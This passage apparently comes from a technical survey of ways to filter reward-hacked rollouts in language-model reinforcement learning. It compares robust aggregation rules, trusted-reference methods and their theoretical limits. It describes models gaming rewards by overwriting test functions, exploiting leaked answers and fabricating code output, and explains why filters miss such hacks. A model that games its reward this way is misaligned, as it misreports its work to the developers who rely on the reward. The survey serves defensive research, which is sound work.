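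This error carries over into training. Allouah and colleagues bound the squared length of the honest gradient at the end of training by 4κG² plus a term that shrinks as the number of steps grows, where G² limits the variance between honest clients' gradients. Ideally this length would reach zero, but more steps don't reduce the 4κG² term. Neither does more data per client, because the term comes from real differences between clients rather than noise.

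The trimmed mean's κ approaches zero as corruption becomes rare. For Krum and the median, the bound on κ stays near a constant because both return something close to one typical contribution. In an extreme example from *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), clients hold −1 and +1 in almost equal numbers. The average is about 0, but Krum and the median return −1 or +1.

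Heterogeneity also lowers the breakdown point, the contamination fraction at which a rule can be pushed arbitrarily far from the right answer. It is 1/n for the plain average, since one contribution is enough, and at most 1/2 for any rule. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the variance between honest gradients grow with the length of their average:

variance ≤ G² + B² · ‖average honest gradient‖²

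The breakdown point is then provably 1/(2 + B²), which is one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1, and one eleventh for B = 3. Below that point, the unavoidable error is proportional to G² · f/(n − (2 + B²)f), which grows rapidly near the limit. Honest rollouts differ greatly from one another, so a filter could fail long before hacks make up half of a batch.

### Bucketing, mixing and clipping

Researchers have tried to reduce these losses by making the contributions more alike before applying a robust rule. Bucketing, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, shuffles the contributions, averages them in groups of s, and passes the group averages to a rule such as Krum. The variance between honest groups falls by a factor of s. However, as with prompt groups, one corrupted member contaminates the whole group, so the corrupted share can rise by up to the same factor. At 10% corruption, just over half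 of all groups of seven would be contaminated. Their proofs require a corrupted share below one quarter with Krum and below one half with the median.

The same work introduced an attack in which malicious clients copy the update of one honest client, making that client's data seem more common than it is. When 5 of 25 clients did this and the honest clients held images of different digits, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum and 64% with the median, but the plain average still reached 93%.

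Nearest-neighbour mixing, the method in *Fixing by Mixing*, avoids the random groups. It replaces each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors, counting itself:

y_i = (1/(n − f)) Σ x_j, summed over the n − f vectors nearest to x_i

If the original rule has coefficient κ, combining it with mixing gives a coefficient of at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1), which is small when corruption is rare. In the seven-vector example with (13, 4), mixing moves Krum's output to exactly (5, 4). This is partly luck, because (4, 4) is only slightly nearer to (13, 4) than to the corrupted pair. Mixing also makes the median worse, moving it from (4, 4) to (3.8, 2.2). With (23, 4) instead of (13, 4), mixing does not correct Krum's output.

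The experiments are more encouraging. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 17 clients whose data differed strongly, and 4 of the clients were malicious. They report the accuracy under the worst of five attacks. Training without attackers reached 98% accuracy.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10% | 36% | 70% |
| Median | 19% | 43% | 75% |
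| Trimmed mean | 27% | 43% | 79% |

An accuracy of 10% is what guessing would achieve. Mixing helps every rule a lot, but even the best combination loses 19 percentage points.

Clipping shortens long vectors without changing their direction. *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) proves that clipping at a fixed length before aggregation destroys the aggregation rule's guarantee. For example, if all honest vectors are identical and ten times longer than the limit, the output has a large error even though the honest vectors do not differ. The paper's method sets the limit from the data by shortening the ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋ longest vectors to the length of the next longest. With n = 256 contributions and f = 25, it shortens 45 vectors. In the seven-vector example, it would cut the honest (13, 4) to about half its length and leave the two corrupted vectors unchanged.

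### Developments in 2025 and 2026

MultiKrum was popular for years before Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) first proved it robust in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, which also gives tighter bounds for Krum. For 256 contributions with f = 25, their formulas give a best possible κ between 1.2 and 6.5 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with m = n − f. No rule can achieve a κ below 0.12. MultiKrum has the better guarantee, although both rules could be far from ideal.

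Mixing lowers Krum's error bound from 5.9 to about 0.65 at f = 3, but leaves it at about 6.5 at f = 25. So the theory supports mixing mainly when hacks are around 1% of the batch, even though mixing worked at much higher rates in the digit experiments.

*H+* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) adds a second check to existing rules. The server uses the output of a rule such as Krum as a reference, compares random segments of each client's vector with it, and keeps only the clients that are among the most similar in every draw. On a 100-class image task where clients' data differed strongly and 20% of clients sent random noise, this raised accuracy from 22% to 54%. But random noise is an easy attack to detect, and a poor reference would make the check keep the wrong clients.

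*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) instead learns each client's weight during training. The server adjusts the weights to lower the clients' weighted loss, with a cap on each weight and a limit on how many clients can have nonzero weight. The method held up with 40% malicious clients, but it depends on long-lived clients that report their own losses. Rollouts are short-lived, and their closest equivalent to a low loss is a high reward, which reward hacks obtain.

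*ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is a software library that includes most of the rules above, the three kinds of preprocessing and a set of attacks. It works on any set of vectors, including those from outside federated learning. It scores each rule by its accuracy under the most damaging attack tested, because a rule that does well against one attack can do badly against another.

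### Applying the rules to rollouts

A literature search found no experiment that applies Krum, the trimmed mean, the coordinate-wise median or SEVER to rollout gradients from a language model. The nearest work changes other parts of training. Blagoev and colleagues filter responses by log-probability or by a second model's judgement. *MC-GRPO* (2026) replaces the mean reward in the advantage formula with the median, which makes training with few rollouts more stable. If most of a group fails, using the median sets the failures' advantages to zero but still rewards the hacks. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) is about weighting tokens and whole responses, not rejecting outliers.

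Without experiments, we can still get some idea of what to expect from the earlier group of 16, which has two hacks and one honest success at +2.08 each and 13 honest failures at −0.48 each. The simplified geometry is the same as before, except that the honest success is now also at right angles to all the others.

With f = 2, Krum gives each failure a score of 5.5, each hack 50 and the success 55. It returns a single failure's gradient, so the update only makes that one failed attempt less likely. If each direction also corresponds to one parameter, each entry is non-zero in at most two of the 16 vectors. The median and a trimmed mean that drops two values at each end then return zero, and the policy learns nothing. Real gradients overlap more than this, but the example shows how easily these rules can discard rare successes along with rare hacks.

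SEVER does much better, removing both hacks and keeping the success, because the hacks' shared direction has the most variance. But if the group had two similar successes and one hack, the same calculation would remove the successes and keep the hack.

Some ordinary rollouts may also have gradients so large that the filter removes them first. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), which trains an agent with GRPO, reports that in a few conversations every token after some point had a gradient about 1,000 times the median. The usual clipping of individual tokens did not catch these gradients. A developer would probably need to limit the size of such gradients before using SEVER.

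Spectral filtering is the most promising of these rules for reward hacking, because gradients from hacks that exploit the same loophole are likely to share a direction. But it can only find a direction in which some rollouts stand out, and deciding whether that direction reflects a hack or a new skill requires information from outside the batch.

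## Checking which guarantees carry over to rollouts

The error bounds for Krum, SEVER and the other rules mostly concern a single aggregation step. In reinforcement learning, each batch depends on earlier updates, so a developer also needs bounds on policy quality after many steps. Zhang and colleagues prove such bounds, including one for a method that filters with SEVER. Their work is the closest existing theory to a reward-hacking filter.

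### Training on corrupted episodes

The adversary in this theory knows the task and the learning algorithm and sees the full training history. After each action, it may replace the reward and the next state with any others. Its only limit is that it can corrupt at most a fraction ε of all episodes. An episode, like a rollout, is one attempt at the task. The adversary can spread the corruption evenly or concentrate it in a few batches.

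No algorithm can fully withstand this adversary, even with unlimited data. Every algorithm has some task on which, with probability at least 1/4, it fails to find a policy within ε/(2(1−γ)) of the best one. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If the reward at each step is at most 1, the total value is at most 1/(1−γ), so the unavoidable loss is ε/2 of that maximum.

The proof uses two tasks that the adversary can make look the same. In both, the agent chooses between actions A and B, then lands in a good state that pays 1 at every step or a bad state that pays nothing. B leads to the good state half the time. With ε = 0.01, A leads there 49.5% of the time in one task and 50.5% in the other, so B is the best choice in the first and A in the second. By changing the outcome of about 1% of episodes, the adversary can make the 49.5% task produce the same data as the 50.5%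 task. The adversary stays within its limit at least half the time, and the learner then has to guess, which gives the probability of 1/4.

Zhang and colleagues also prove performance bounds for particular algorithms. Natural policy gradient repeatedly fits a linear model that predicts the return from an action, then shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted returns. If corrupted rewards stay between 0 and 1, each one has a limited effect on the fit. The model's squared error then rises by order ε and the policy's loss is of order √ε, even without a filter.

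If corrupted rewards can be arbitrarily large, a single one can ruin the fit, so Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) fits the model with SEVER. This keeps the squared error at order √ε, so the policy's loss is of order ε^(1/4).

| Result | Corrupted rewards | Order of the loss | Size at ε = 0.01, before constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | Any | ε/(2(1−γ)) | 0.005 |
| Natural policy gradient, no filter | Between 0 and 1 | √ε | 0.1 |
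| Filtered Policy Gradient | Unlimited | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 |

A reward hack earns no more than a correct solution, so its rescaled reward never exceeds 1. The relevant guarantee is therefore the one for training without a filter. FPG's bound is weaker because it covers a stronger adversary, so it doesn't show that filtering does harm, but it also gives no reason to add a filter.

Both upper bounds require assumptions that language models are unlikely to satisfy. The value of every action must be a linear function of known features, whatever the policy. The learner must also be able to start episodes from a distribution that covers the situations the best policy would meet. κ measures this coverage and is about 1 when coverage is good. In language-model training, rollouts normally start from the prompt, and a weak policy may never reach the intermediate steps of a good solution. Zhang and colleagues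 have a bound that doesn't need the second assumption, but it is of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. With ε = 0.01, d²ε^(1/7) is about 0.5 even for a single feature.

The constants matter too. The full bound for natural policy gradient is of order W√(|A|κε/(1−γ)³), where |A| is the number of actions and W limits the weights of the linear model. A language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at each step, so even with W = κ = 1, γ = 0 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 32, while the best possible value is 1. The theorems therefore show how losses grow with ε but don't give a usable limit for a language model.

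### Small corruptions are harder to catch

Zhang and colleagues also tested FPG on six robot control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, where neither assumption holds. They corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the rewards and multiplying them by δ. For each algorithm, they chose the most damaging δ from seven values between 1 and 64. TRPO, a standard algorithm closely related to natural policy gradient, failed on every task at δ = 64. At δ = 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backwards. FPG performed about as well under attack as TRPO did on clean data. The practical version of FPG removes a fixed fraction 2ε of the data, so it needs an estimate of ε, which the theorem does not require.

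On the hardest task, a simulated humanoid, the filter caught a larger share of the corrupted data as δ increased. It caught less at δ = 1, 2 and 4, but TRPO learned well at those values without the filter. A reward hack resembles δ = 1 more than δ = 64, so this filter would probably miss many hacks.

TRPO's success against small corruptions is only partly reassuring. In the MuJoCo tests, running backwards received a high reward in 1% of episodes and its normal low reward in the other 99%, so small corruptions could not make it worthwhile. A working hack gets its reward every time, so the training data contains no rollouts in which the same behaviour gets the zero it should have scored.

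### Five conditions behind the guarantees

Robust aggregation and its extensions to reinforcement learning rely on several conditions. The table gives a verdict on each for rollouts.

| Condition | Why the theory needs it | Verdict for rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted contributions are a minority | The rule can trust what most contributions have in common | Holds early in training but can fail once a hack spreads |
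| Honest variance is bounded | Honest contributions stay near their average | Holds, but the bound is too loose to separate out hacks |
| Honest contributions are independent | Their noise cancels in the average | Fails within a prompt group, roughly holds between groups |
| The honest average points where developers want | Recovering it is then the right goal | Depends on how well the reward measures honest work |
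| The corrupted share does not depend on past updates | ε stays below a fixed limit | Fails when the policy can learn the hack |

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly an honest majority can disappear. They trained small models on sums of decimal numbers with deliberately flawed checkers. One accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all the wrong answers the model gave, and training stalled because almost every rollout earned the reward. With other flaws, performance collapsed even though the checker had accepted very few wrong answers at the start. A low initial hack rate is therefore weak evidence that the majority will stay honest.

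The variance condition formally holds because advantages are bounded and gradients are finite, but the variance bound must be large enough to allow for rare honest successes. Suppose a group of 16 rollouts has one success and 15 failures, and the log-probability gradients again all have length 1 and are at right angles. The average rollout gradient has length 0.25, and the success's gradient lies 3.63 away from it. A rule loose enough to keep that success will also keep a lone hack with the same advantage.

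Rollouts in one group are not independent, since GRPO makes their advantages sum to zero. They can also share errors. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems from a small Qwen model. Errors by the automatic checker had a correlation ρ of 0.53 within groups. The effective number of independent errors in a group of size k is

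k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which is only 1.70 for a group of eight. In a partial run with a larger model, the correlation was 0.66 and the effective number 1.43. These are marking errors rather than hacks, and differences in difficulty between prompts may explain part of the correlation.

Robust rules allow corrupted contributions to be correlated, because attackers can collude, but they need a limit on how many contributions are corrupted. Correlation makes that number harder to predict. If hacks averaged 10% of rollouts and were independent, their share in a batch of 256 would typically vary by about 2 percentage points. If they had Xin's correlation of 0.53 within groups of 16, the batch would be equivalent to about 29 independent rollouts, and the share would vary by nearly 6 points. Some batches would then exceed a limit of 20%, even though that is twice the average share.

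Federated theory defines its target as the average of the honest clients. For rollouts, this target is only as good as the reward for honest work. Even if a filter removes every hack, the checker may still reject correct answers. This seems to do limited harm. When Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected correct answers in a common format, the model learned to avoid the format and eventually scored about as well as it did with clean training.

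Accepting honest but faulty work is a more serious problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training with real test suites that accept some wrong programs. In one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs. The average results did not reveal this, because the run's held-out gap stayed within the preset margin. These attempts are honest, so a hack filter should keep them, and training on the honest average will then reinforce some of the bugs in the policy.

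### When the policy changes the corrupted share

The last condition is the hardest to repair. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary respond to past updates, but the total corruption still has to stay within ε. Over 200 steps, a 1% limit allows the equivalent of two fully corrupted batches. A policy that hacks in 79% of rollouts, as in the Qwen3-4B runs, would use that up in three steps.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe how the share changes in a simple model of GRPO. Let TPR be the probability that the checker rewards a correct response, let FPR be the probability that it rewards a wrong one, and let J = TPR − FPR. The share p of wrong responses to a prompt then follows

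dp/dt = −η · (J/σ(p)) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the reward. If J is positive, wrong responses die out, and noise in the reward only slows this down. If J is negative, they take over. Training on Python programming tasks with random errors showed the same switch at J = 0.

This is reassuring for random errors, but in the model every wrong response has the same chance of a reward. Suppose 20% of responses are correct, 1% are hacks that always work, and 79% are honest failures. If the checker makes no other mistakes, FPR is 1/80 and J is about 0.99. But every hack still earns full reward, so the update favours hacks as well as correct solutions. If hacks replace honest failures, FPR rises towards 1 and J falls towards 0.

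Rad and colleagues also find that when several kinds of correct response earn the same reward, the one that is most common at the start eventually dominates. If the same holds for a hack that earns full reward, honest solutions should dominate on this prompt, where they start out 20 times as common, and the hack should dominate on a hard prompt where it starts out more common. This fits the earlier evidence that honest success limits hacking. Real training is more complicated, though, because learning a hack on one prompt can make it more common on others.

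The kind of error matters as well as its frequency. Egashira and colleagues compared checkers that made random errors with ones that accepted any response containing a particular word. Randomly rewarding 20% of wrong answers, or randomly rejecting 50% of correct ones, only delayed learning. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of correct reasoning, and its performance levelled off below the level reached with clean training. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output, and its true score fell almost to zero.

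A flawed reward does not always lead to more hacking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the share of false positives did not grow in any of three model families, and in one it fell. Doubling the length of training did not change the flat result. According to the paper, these test suites were still right more often than not, so J was positive. Whether hacking increases therefore depends on whether the flaw rewards a behaviour that the policy can learn and repeat, which a developer may not know before training.

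### Why the batch alone cannot identify a hack

Suppose two developers use the same prompts and the same reward program. The first wants a correct function for the median of two lists. The second is testing whether models can make run_tests() report success by any means. If both start from the same policy and use the same random numbers, their training runs will contain identical rollouts, rewards and gradients. Any rule that uses only the batch must then give both developers the same update, even though overwriting the tests is a hack for the first developer and a correct solution for the second.

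*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that, without some restriction on how rewards are corrupted, every learning method has a worst-case loss of at least half the maximum possible. The observed reward is C(R), where R is the true reward, between 0 and 1, and C is a corruption function. If we replace R with 1 − R, and replace C with a function that first undoes this change and then applies C, the observed rewards stay the same but the best behaviour becomes the worst.

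Limiting corruption to a few states (situations the agent can be in) is not enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct tasks with at most two corrupt states in which both a standard agent and a Bayesian agent that accounts for possible corruption end up with almost the worst possible true reward. The average loss is 1 − 1/n for n states that might be corrupt, or 0.99 for 100 states. The agent can observe a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other observation that could contradict a corrupt state's high reward.

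This explains why Zhang and colleagues' lower bound looks so much milder. Their adversary can change only a fraction ε of episodes, so the learner can still estimate roughly how good each action is from the rest. A flawed test, however, changes the reward of every rollout that exploits it. If hacks make up 1% of a batch, ε is 0.01 for the batch as a whole but 1 among the rollouts that overwrite the tests. Sampling more of those rollouts doesn't correct the error, because they all get the same wrong reward.

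Escaping the problem takes information from outside the batch. The assumption of an honest majority is itself information of this kind, because the data cannot show that the more common behaviour is the intended one. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward if, for every state, one of two things holds:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from somewhere known to be free of corruption.
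- The agent can observe it from more than 2q places, of which at most q are corrupt, so that a majority vote gives the right answer.

For a coding task, the trusted observation could be a set of tests that the policy cannot alter, or a careful human review. A vote could use three separately written checkers if no response can fool more than one of them. The checkers need different weaknesses because, as Ono and colleagues note in discussing earlier work, groups of reward models fail when all their members reward the same irrelevant feature. If every source is wrong in a consistent way, the data again look the same as clean data from another task.

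### Federated reinforcement learning has separate agents

*Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Fan, Ma et al., 2021) studies a setting where much of the federated reasoning applies. K agents, such as hospitals that cannot share patient records, each work on their own copy of the same task. Each agent collects B rollouts with the current policy, averages their gradients and sends the average to a server. The paper assumes that fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine.

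The server picks a central gradient from those that are close to more than half of the others, then averages all the gradients near it. The theory assumes that every honest gradient lies within a distance σ of the true gradient. Two honest gradients are then at most 2σ apart, so accepting everything within 2σ of the centre keeps all the honest gradients. Any corrupted gradient that is accepted is at most 3σ from the true gradient. The server first tries a tighter threshold, because averaging over many rollouts brings honest gradients closer together.

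In the group of 16 with one success, σ would have to be at least 3.63, so the filter would accept any gradient within 7.26 of its centre. No rollout gradient there can be longer than 3.87, and the most central one, an ordinary failure, has length 0.26, so the filter would never reject anything. The tighter threshold does not help, because a single rollout has nothing to average.

With separate agents, the guarantee is useful. The number of rollouts each agent needs is proportional to

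K^(−2/3) + α^(4/3)

before constants, where α is the corrupted fraction of agents. One honest agent working alone has a value of 1. Ten honest agents have 0.22, and ten agents with three corrupted have 0.42. So joining the group still pays, although adding more agents does not shrink the second term.

Experiments on three simulated control tasks agree with this. Three of the ten agents were attackers that sent random vectors, acted at random, or reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 2.5. On the cheetah task, the group using the filter did about as well as ten honest agents. It did only slightly worse against attackers that knew the filter and aimed for its 3σ limit.

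Fan and colleagues' method works because a corrupted agent cannot change the rewards that the others receive. The server also collects some rollouts of its own, which attackers cannot alter. But if every copy of the task had the same flawed reward, all ten agents could follow the protocol perfectly, and so count as honest under the theory, while still learning the same hack. The paper also assumes that the agents face identical tasks and leaves different tasks to future work.

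### Certifying the sign of an advantage

Ono and colleagues' method, SignCert-PO, is for training in which a learned reward model scores the responses. It measures how easily an error in that model could reverse each update, and it does not assume an honest majority.

A typical reward model turns a response into a list of features h_j and multiplies them by weights w to get a score. As in Dr.GRPO, the advantage is the score minus the group average. Ono and colleagues prove that the smallest change in w that can flip the advantage's sign has length

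Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. An advantage is fragile if it is small, or if the response has features far from the group average. To allow for errors of length up to r in the weights, SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by 1 − r/Δ_j.

Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but one has features at distance 2 from the average and the other at distance 10. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With r = 0.2, the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. The update still makes the typical response more likely, though by less, and makes the unusual one less likely. The method sets r from the values of Δ in the batch, so it reverses a chosen fraction of the advantages. These could include the advantage of a rare honest success with unusual features.

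Ono and colleagues tested SignCert-PO on summarisation, using a larger reward model to stand in for true quality. With Pythia 1B, 60.0% of SignCert-PO's summaries beat human-written ones, compared with 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. The extra computation was negligible. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, however, SignCert-PO scored 66.0%, slightly below Dr.GRPO's 66.9%, while a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO also still needed a penalty for drifting from the original model. When that penalty was very small, neither SignCert-PO nor Dr.GRPO prevented a collapse.

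The certificate shows that a sign is stable, not that it is correct. A reward model can be confidently wrong about a hack, and the hack's advantage may then keep its sign under any small change in the weights. The formula also does not apply directly to rewards from running tests, since a test program has no such weights. Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score from the larger reward model, so even this approach used trusted information from outside the batch.

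## Supplying a trusted reference direction

A server with a small amount of clean data can compute its own update from that data and compare the clients' updates with it. FLTrust, a defence by Cao and colleagues, works this way. Because the trusted direction comes from the clean data, the method does not need most clients to be honest.

### How FLTrust works

The server first collects a root dataset, a small set of examples that people have checked. The standard size is 100 examples. Each training round then has four steps:

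1. Each client i sends its update g_i, and the server computes its own update g_0 on the root dataset in the same way.
2. The server gives each client a trust score, TS_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g_0)). A client whose update is at 90 degrees or more to g_0 gets zero.
3. The server rescales every client's update to the length of g_0, so that ḡ_i = (‖g_0‖ / ‖g_i‖) g_i.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighting each by its trust score: g = Σ TS_i ḡ_i / Σ TS_i.

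The server uses its own update g_0 to weight and rescale the clients' updates, but leaves it out of the average. On handwritten digits, training on the root dataset alone gave a test error of 21%, while FLTrust stayed at 5% or 6% with or without an attack, so the clients contribute a lot that the 100 root examples cannot. When Cao and colleagues allowed negative trust scores, the error rose to 28% without an attack and at least 90% with one. When they left out the rescaling, clients that multiplied their updates by 100 raised the error to 94%.

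The original experiments used small models on five image datasets and one dataset of phone sensor readings. With 20% malicious clients, FLTrust's error under attacks meant to raise it was at most 4 percentage points higher than plain averaging's error with no attack. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs, an attack designed against the trimmed mean and the median raised their errors to 72% and 75%, while FLTrust's error was 20%. On digits, FLTrust tolerated existing attacks from up to 90% of clients. It also tolerated an attack designed against it, though from a smaller share of clients.

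If c_i are the positive cosines, the average's component along g_0 is ‖g_0‖ Σc_i² / Σc_i, which is always positive. So even if every client is malicious, together they cannot reverse the update. They can still add a component perpendicular to g_0. For example, an update with a cosine of 0.3 gets a positive score, but its perpendicular component is 95% as long as the whole update.

Cao and colleagues also prove an error bound that holds for any number of malicious clients. It requires a strongly convex loss (roughly, one shaped like a single bowl), which language models do not have. The remaining error grows with √(d/|D_0|), where d is the number of parameters and |D_0| the size of the root dataset. For 4 billion parameters and 100 examples this factor is about 6,300, so the bound is too loose to be useful at that scale.

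The proof also assumes that the root dataset and the clients' data come from the same distribution. Cao and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by drawing more and more of the root dataset from a single class. On CIFAR-10 with no malicious clients, the error stayed at 18% until that class made up 40% of the root dataset. It was 21% when the class made up 60%, and 90% when it made up 80%, which is no better than guessing. The poor reference alone caused this increase. Under attack, the method failed at a lower share, with an error of up to 68% when the class made up 60%.

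### Poisoned updates that agree with the reference

FLTrust excludes a client only if its update has no positive component along the reference, and many harmful updates have one. *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) measured this with ten clients fine-tuning the last layer of an image model on sketches. Each malicious client added a small pattern to 20% of its training sketches and labelled them "donut", to teach the model to label any sketch with the pattern a donut. The root dataset had 1,000 examples.

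| Malicious clients | Attack success, plain average | Attack success, FLTrust | Malicious share of weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.9% | 1.8% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 4.0% | 26.6% |
| 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 100% |

FLTrust helped a lot when some clients were honest, but it gave every client a positive trust score in every round. Across these runs and others in which clients mislabelled circles as donuts, malicious clients' scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.29, and honest clients' scores between 0.38 and 0.43. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that most of each malicious client's data was clean, so its update agreed with the reference in most directions. The poisoned part of the update then entered the average with the rest. With half the clients malicious, the attack's success rate was still rising at the end of training, from 3.0% at round 40 to 4.0% at round 50.

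Reward hacks are likely to get positive trust for the same reason. A response that overwrites run_tests() may also follow the required format, define the right function and contain ordinary working code. Most of the tokens that contribute to its gradient could also appear in an honest solution.

In reinforcement learning, rescaling also has the side effect of erasing differences in gradient length. In the earlier group of 16, a failure's gradient is about a quarter as long as a rewarded rollout's, but Step 3 would make all 16 equally long. A gentler variant shortens only the updates that are longer than g_0. In Cao and colleagues' digit experiments, its error was 6% throughout, almost as low as the full method's.

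### Three directions

A small example shows what a reference can and cannot do. Let r, u and h be orthogonal unit vectors. The reference points along r. The vector u represents something useful that the clean data do not cover, and h represents the hack. An honest rollout contributes 0.8r + 0.6u, and a hacking rollout contributes 0.6r + 0.8h, so each contribution has length 1. The batch contains one honest rollout and two hacking rollouts.

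Each rollout's trust score is its cosine with r, which is 0.8 for the honest rollout and 0.6 for each of the two hacks. The scores sum to 2, so the weighted average has a hack component of (2 × 0.6 × 0.8)/2 = 0.48.

| Rule | r | u | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| FLTrust | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Keep only rollouts with a cosine above 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Project the average onto r | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
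| Project the average onto r and u | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0 |

Trust weighting barely reduces the hack. A cut-off at 0.7 works much better, but only because the honest rollout happens to be closer to the reference than the hacks are. An honest rollout containing more that the reference lacks, such as 0.5r + 0.87u, would fall further below the cut-off than the hacks at 0.6.

Projection keeps only the part of the update that lies along the trusted directions. It removes the hack completely, whatever share of the batch is hacked, without anyone having to identify the hacks. It also removes u, because projecting onto r removes all unfamiliar directions. Adding u to the trusted directions solves the problem here, but a developer would need clean data that already teach u.

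### Ranking problems by agreement with a trusted set

The closest counterpart to FLTrust in language-model training is *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026), which ranks whole problems. It keeps a small validation set of problems with reliable rewards. At the start of each round, the current policy attempts these problems, and the average of their GRPO gradients becomes the reference. *GradAlign* then estimates a gradient for each candidate training problem, ranks the candidates by cosine similarity with the reference, and trains on the top fraction (1,280 of 5,120 in the standard setting).

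One GradAlign experiment replaced the rewards on half the training problems with coin flips. After 100 steps, the model's average accuracy on competition mathematics was 44.4% with GradAlign, 39.1% with an existing method that compares training problems only with each other, and 37.2% with random selection. Corrupted problems made up 17.8% of GradAlign's selection at the start and 29.9% at step 100, compared with 33.5% and 47.5% for the existing method, which uses no trusted data, so the reference added information.

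However, coin-flip rewards are easier to filter than hacks because they give a corrupted problem an expected gradient of zero. GradAlign also accepts or rejects whole problems, so it cannot separate a hack from an honest attempt at the same prompt.

The trusted set could be very small. When the target task was a number game called Countdown, accuracy was 32.7% with 10 validation problems and 34.0% with 100, compared with 10.4% for random selection. These validation problems came from the target task, and Yang and colleagues warn that a set from a different task would steer training towards the wrong problems. Training directly on the validation set improved accuracy on those problems but not on the test problems.

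### Projecting onto directions from clean training

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, apply projection to reward hacking. Their method, trusted-direction gradient alignment, starts with a small number of supervised training steps on clean data. For each weight matrix, they compute the total change ΔW from these steps and split it by singular value decomposition:

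ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each term is a simple change to the matrix. The vector v_i selects a pattern in the matrix's input, u_i is the direction in which the output changes in response, and σ_i is the strength of the change. The method keeps the K strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U. It also gives each direction a weight α_i = σ_i / (σ_1 + … + σ_K), and places these weights on the diagonal of a matrix Λ. During reinforcement learning, it replaces the gradient G of each weight matrix with

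G∥ = U Λ Uᵀ G

The matrices apply from right to left: Uᵀ computes the gradient's component along each trusted direction, Λ scales these components, and U turns them back into a gradient. If K is 3 and the singular values are 6, 3 and 1, the update keeps 60%, 30% and 10% of the gradient's components along the three respective directions and nothing orthogonal to them. With K = 1, the update is an ordinary projection of the gradient onto the trusted direction.

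This restriction is severe. At rank 1, a matrix with 2,000 outputs keeps only one of its output directions. But the input side is unrestricted, so the policy can still learn to produce a trusted change in response to a new input pattern. A hack that needs only trusted output directions could therefore get through.

The motivation comes from *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which found that the strongest singular direction of each matrix's change recovers over 99% of the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning and moves almost in a straight line during training. Deng, Huang and colleagues compared this direction at steps 20 and 80. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a run that learned to hack, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. This is a correlation from a single comparison,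 and learning a new honest skill might also change the direction.

To test the method, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 24,379 mathematics problems with the loophole described earlier, a fake problem number that gives away the answer. The loophole comes from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). The true reward is the model's score when the loophole is absent. Two of the comparison methods favour flat optima, where small parameter changes barely affect the reward. One of them, sharpness-aware minimisation, updates the original parameters using the gradient at a nearby point where performance is worse.

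The other, gradient regularisation, comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient length from the training objective:

J(θ) − γ ‖∇J(θ)‖²

Here J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The argument is that similar responses should have similar true quality, so a sharp peak in the proxy reward is probably an error in the proxy. To estimate the penalty's effect, the program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and computes the gradient again.

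| Method | Peak true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

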